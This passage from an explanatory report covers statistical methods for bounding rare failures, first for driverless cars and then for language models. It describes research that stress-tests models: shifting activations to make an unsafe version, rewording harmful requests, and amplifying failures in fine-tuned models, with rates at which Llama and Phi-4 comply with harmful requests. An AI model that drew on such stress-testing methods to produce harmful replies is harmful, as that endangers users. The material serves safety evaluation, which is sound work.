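If one death occurs, applying their theorem to the human rate raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. In the worst prior, the 90% is now at the minimum instead of the goal. A death is almost impossible at that minimum, so it counts heavily against the belief that the car is safe. Most of the increase comes from the choice of minimum. If the assessor could defend a minimum of one death in 10^11 miles, about 710 million miles would be enough. A higher minimum seems reasonable if the count includes deaths like the motorcyclist's, which perhaps no improvement in the car's driving could have prevented.

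Zhao and colleagues' comparison makes the gap between methods look larger than it is. After one death, they list 3.88 billion miles for their method and 243 million for the classical one. The first figure supports a claim of at most 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles. The second matches what a normal approximation requires for a much weaker claim, at most 1.09, and that approximation is poor with a single death. The ordinary upper bound requires 1.15 billion miles to support the claim of 0.412.

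The 2020 paper also considers a new version of the car, or the same car in a new city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs 19 million, and if 80% sure, 170 million. That 170 million is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor was 90% sure that the old version met its goal but has only a comparison with it for the new one. If there is any doubt about the comparison, a very long clean record for the old version eventually weakens the case for the new one, because it becomes more plausible that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is not.

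Data on more frequent events cannot replace data on deaths. In the 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues fitted trend models to 528 disengagements of Waymo test cars over 51 months. The better models predicted a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Zhao and colleagues consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims, because the latest software update might have broken the trend and the models could not detect this until the next failure.

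Carmakers can reduce the mileage they need by testing parts of the system separately. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes BMW's approach with an invented example of three sensors, two of which must detect a pedestrian before the car brakes. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. If they fail independently, the estimated probability that the car doesn't brake is 0.000011. Reaching that estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters. This hundredfold reduction depends on independence. If thick fog blinded all three sensors in one encounter in 10,000, the true probability would be about ten times higher, and there would be a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 encounters included such fog.

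### What each record can bound

| | Chat sample | Driverless miles |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 700,000 turns in two weeks | 271.3 million miles since 2019 |
| A frequent failure, with its 95% upper bound | Fabricated facts: 322 per 100,000 turns, at most 334 | Injury crashes: 0.67 per million miles, at most 0.76 |
| A rare failure | One never seen: at most 0.43 per 100,000 turns | Deaths: at most 1.75 per 100 million miles, if there was one |
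| How people learn of failures | AI graders read the replies | Crash reports and police records |
| Standard for comparison | The previous model | Human drivers on similar streets |

Both records measure frequent failures precisely. The main remaining doubt is about the benchmark for the cars and the graders for the chatbot. An injury crash is hard to overlook, but the graders may all miss a well-hidden lie in a chatbot's reply, and the narrow range around 322 doesn't account for such misses.

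The cars' record provides more evidence about the rarest failures than the chat sample does. At the human death rate, 271.3 million miles would contain about three deaths, barely enough for a clean record to be informative. A sample of 700,000 conversations would contain an average of 0.07 cases of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, so finding none would be likely whether or not the failure exists. To match the cars, OpenAI would have to grade about 40 times as many conversations. A large chatbot has that much traffic within weeks, whereas a fleet of cars has to drive every additional mile. The obstacle for the chatbot is grading enough conversations reliably before the next release replaces the model.

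## Estimating failures too rare for the record to show

An analyst who cannot wait for more failures can try sampling more demands, but the number needed rises quickly as failures become rarer. Among n independent demands, each with failure probability p, the number of failures averages np, with a standard deviation of about √(np) when p is small. The relative standard error of the estimate is therefore about 1/√(np). Reducing it to 10% requires an np of about 100, which means about 100/p demands with plain sampling.

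| Failure probability, p | Demands for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Demands for a relative standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion |

The last row matches Williams and colleagues' example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. At one cent per graded reply, a billion replies would cost $10 million. Importance sampling, splitting and extreme-value extrapolation can all reduce the number of samples needed, but each requires an assumption that plain sampling does not.

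### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the analyst draws more often from the cases most likely to fail, then gives those cases less weight to undo the distortion. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in real use and Q(x) the probability with which the analyst draws it. Let h(x) be 1 if the case ends in failure and 0 if it does not. Then

p = Σ P(x)h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x),

so the estimate from k cases drawn with probabilities Q is the average of [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x) over those cases.

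Suppose one request in 1,000 asks about drug doses. The assistant gives dangerous advice on 1% of these and never on anything else, so p is 0.00001. The analyst tests 10,000 requests, half of them about doses, and finds about 50 failures. Dose questions are 500 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure gets a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. The estimate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or 0.00001, with a relative standard error of about 14%. Plain sampling would need five million requests to be as precise.

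Now suppose the assistant also gives dangerous advice on 1% of questions about electrical repairs, which make up one request in 500. The true p is then 0.00003. If the analyst leaves these questions out of the test, the estimate is still 0.00001, with an apparent error of 14%, but the estimate is only a third of the true value.

The formula therefore requires Q(x) to be above zero wherever a failure can happen, but a test that meets this condition can still produce the underestimate. If the other 5,000 requests in the test are an ordinary mix, about ten of them concern electrical repairs, and there is a 90% chance that the assistant handles all ten safely. In that case, the analyst again reports 0.00001. If the assistant fails on one of the ten, that failure has a weight of about 2 and the estimate rises to 0.00021, which is seven times too high. The average over many such tests is correct,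 but most individual tests give an underestimate that looks reliable.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to the randomness in a model's replies. A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of one) at random from a weighted list, so the same request can get a safe reply 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. The researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed shift to its activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token. They sampled replies from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. To keep the two versions close, the researchers could blend the versions' token probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few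 tokens.

Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. Importance sampling generally matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They report that 500 replies are enough to estimate a probability of around 0.0001.

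The evidence is weaker at such low rates than the headline result suggests. If the probability of a harmful reply is 0.0001, a reference set of 10,000 replies contains one harmful reply on average, but 37% of the time it contains none. The comparison left out requests whose reference set contained no harmful replies. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 × 10^−12, far too low for the reference sets to confirm.

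Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, showed how missing a region can make an estimate too low. They used TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and tuned importance sampling to find highly toxic continuations of one opening. The method of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate within about 3% of the reference. They then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The reference rate rose to 0.000289, but the estimate rose only to 0.000121, 58% too low, because the tuned sampler seldom produced the milder stories that now counted. A second importance-sampling method was 61% too low. Retuning would probably have helped, but an analyst without a reference would have had no sign that it was needed.

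Importance sampling can also work without an unsafe model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) looked for stories by TinyStories-8M that were very hard to read. They repeatedly cut a story at a random point, had the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version by a rule that favoured unreadable text. They then reweighted the results to correct for that rule. Compared with ordinary sampling of 4.2 million stories, which generated about the same number of tokens, this method gave much narrower confidence intervals for the rarest scores and reached scores that ordinary sampling never produced. They had only internal checks on the estimates for those scores. Doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates for the rarest scores by almost their full value, so they consider these estimates likely to be right only to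 the order of magnitude.

### Splitting

A rare failure often happens in stages, and splitting estimates the probability of each stage separately. If a run must pass levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K before it fails, then

p = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × … × P(L_K | L_(K−1)).

Suppose an agent's serious breaches develop through five stages, and 10% of the runs that reach one stage go on to the next, so p is 0.00001. The analyst starts 1,000 runs, saves the state of the 100 or so that reach the first stage, and restarts ten copies of each. Repeating this at every stage takes 5,000 partial runs. If the copies behaved independently, the relative standard error would be about 21%. Plain sampling would need 2.2 million runs to match that. But copies of the same run share a history, so the real error is larger.

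How well this works depends on the choice of stages. If some breaches happen without the early warning signs that define the stages, the analyst will discard most of the runs that were about to fail.

Liu and colleagues used a form of splitting whose estimates are correct on average, however the stages are chosen. They paused partly written stories at checkpoints and sorted them into groups. They then copied stories in sparse groups and dropped some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group kept its total probability. Since every token came from the original model, they could reuse the samples after lowering the toxicity threshold. At the lowest threshold, the errors of their four versions ranged from about 1% to 14%.

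For one opening, the reference rate was 0.0000124, and each run was limited to 14,336 stories. The best version grouped stories by the model's activations at first and by toxicity later. Its savings were modest, since plain sampling would have taken about twice as many stories for the same precision. Its 40 runs averaged 0.0000129, but their standard deviation was 0.00002, larger than the rate. Grouping by toxicity alone was less efficient than plain sampling, and grouping at random gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. The two importance-sampling methods also varied more from run to run than plain sampling would have, so the savings that Angell and colleagues found do not carry over to every task.

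The reference value is based on only 13 toxic stories among about a million, so its standard error is 28% of that value. The close match between 0.0000129 and 0.0000124 is therefore partly luck.

Liu and colleagues compared runs of 1,024 replies from Llama-3.1-8B with 10,000 replies drawn by plain sampling. For three harmful requests, with reference rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, the average of five runs was off by 14% to 26%. These failures are common enough to measure by plain sampling, so the test gives little evidence about rare ones.

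*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating the probability of much rarer events. The model always picks its most likely next token, and the randomness comes from the input, such as a string of random Python code. The event is that the model picks one particular token. For very small models of one, two and four layers, Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion inputs to establish reference rates between 10^−9 and 10^−5, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that triggered the token, performed best.

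In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that this search often turned up no trigger for the rarest tokens, so the estimate was zero. The original scoring hid this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers, which nobody has in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead applied splitting to the activations, raising the target token's score level by level and multiplying the conditional probabilities. Their estimates centred closest to the reference rates but scattered widely, and some were far too low because the assumed distribution of activations did not match the real one.

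A competing method from Wu and Hilton divides each activation into two parts and combines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. Its estimates varied less but were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. It therefore scored better than splitting when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, and usually worse when they penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally. An analyst who must not understate a danger could reasonably prefer it.

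### Extreme-value extrapolation

Some requests are far more likely than others to produce a failure, and a larger set of requests will probably contain worse ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst request will be. They first measure the failure probability q of each request in a test set and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises with q. For many distributions, extreme-value theory predicts that the highest scores follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. The researchers fit the line

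ln(1/n) = aψ + b

to the ten highest scores, where 1/n is that share, and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

For example, suppose the fitted line gives a worst failure probability of 0.001 among 100 requests and 0.01 among 1,000. Then −ln q falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Because the line is straight, every further tenfold increase in requests reduces −ln q by another third. The forecast is then 0.046 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 0.13 for the worst of 100,000.

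Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models and their base versions, which lacked the later training that makes a model a safe assistant. For each of 19 dangerous substances, another model wrote 100,000 requests, and the researchers calculated the probability that each would produce one fixed sentence of harmful instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of 50. Fitting a standard curve to all the scores, instead of only the ten highest, gave an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% when only the ten highest scores were used.

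Harmful instructions can take many forms, so the probability of one fixed sentence is only a rough proxy for the probability that a model gives such instructions. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 requests and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would fail more than half the time. In every test, the requests used to check a forecast came from the same source as those used to make it.

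Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, extrapolate from a deliberately worsened model instead of from the worst requests. In their main example, they trained Qwen3-8B further to write a secure comparison of two secret codes. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. They reversed this training's change to the token probabilities and continued past the original model until failures became common. One batch of 1,024 replies contained 124 failures. They used the token probabilities in those 124 replies to calculate how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes along the way, and extrapolated in a straight line back to the trained model.

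Small errors in the slope matter over such a distance. If the line runs from 0.12 down to 0.00001, a 10% error in the slope changes the answer by a factor of about 2.6. Even so, 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The estimates reached rates as low as about 0.00001 with up to about 1,000 labelled replies, whereas direct measurement can need hundreds of thousands.

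Reichherzer and colleagues also used the same failures for importance sampling. This was more accurate for short expressions, where failures took a single form, but was sometimes far off for longer code, where they took several. Since both estimates come from one batch, an analyst can compare them with almost no extra work and treat a large disagreement as a warning.

### Random replies and varied requests

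If q(x) is the probability that request x gets a bad reply, then the failure probability p in a deployment record is the average of q(x) over the requests that users send. Most of the experiments above fix the request and estimate q(x), whereas a deployment record usually contains one reply to each of many different requests.

Two assistants can both have a p of 0.0001 for different reasons. One fails with probability 0.0001 on each request, while the other always fails on one request in 10,000 and never on the rest. A log with one reply per request looks the same for both, but repeating requests from the log would distinguish them. The difference matters because asking again usually fixes the first assistant's failures but never the second's.

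Slight changes in wording can change q(x) greatly. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each. For Phi-4, one request had an estimated failure probability of about one in a million, while the estimate for its worst rewording was 19%. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be nearly useless for predicting how often the model will fail when thousands of users ask in their own words.

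Angell and colleagues also used 30% of these rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But the split was random, so nearly every original request had rewordings in both groups, which made the task easier than predicting the risk from requests on new subjects.

| Experiment | What varied | Reference for comparison | Rate at which the reference would contain ten failures |
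|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Replies to fixed requests | 10,000 replies per request | 1 in 1,000 |
| Reichherzer and colleagues, main example | Replies to a fixed request | A few hundred thousand replies | A few in 100,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, stories | Continuations of fixed openings | 1,048,576 stories | 1 in 100,000 |
| Dorman and colleagues | Continuations of a fixed opening | 4.2 million stories | 1 in 420,000 |
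| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Inputs, with a fixed output for each | 4.3 billion inputs | 1 in 430 million |
| Jones and colleagues, main test | Requests | Up to 90,000 further requests | Does not apply, since they calculated each probability |

An analyst can estimate p for a chatbot by taking a random sample of requests from the log, estimating q(x) for each by importance sampling or splitting, and averaging the results. This removes most of the noise from random replies but none of the uncertainty about which requests users send. If one request in 10,000 always fails, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such request, however precisely the analyst estimates q(x) for the requests it does contain.

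Applying importance sampling to the requests themselves would help, but calculating the weights requires knowing each request's probability in real use. Wu and Hilton knew these probabilities because they had designed the inputs. For real traffic, an analyst can at best estimate the shares of broad types of request, such as questions about drug doses.

### Failures these methods cannot recover

All these methods rely on a rule or a grader to recognise failures, and more efficient sampling does not correct its false flags or the failures it misses.

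No sampling method can estimate the probability of a failure that needs conditions absent from the data. Importance sampling reweights cases the analyst could draw. Splitting restarts runs from states the system reached. Extreme-value extrapolation extends the tail of one population of requests, but Jones and colleagues warn that attackers may adapt their requests to the model and that users may put it to new uses.

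Suppose a share c of future demands will arrive under conditions absent from the data, and the analyst has an upper bound B on the failure probability under the old ones. Without other evidence, the most that the analyst can claim is

p ≤ (1 − c)B + c,

because every demand under the new conditions might fail. If B is one in a million and c is one in 10,000, p could be as high as about 0.0001, a hundred times B. Further sampling under the old conditions can lower B but not c. To lower the limit on p, the analyst has to test the system under the new conditions, or the operator has to prevent it from running in them.
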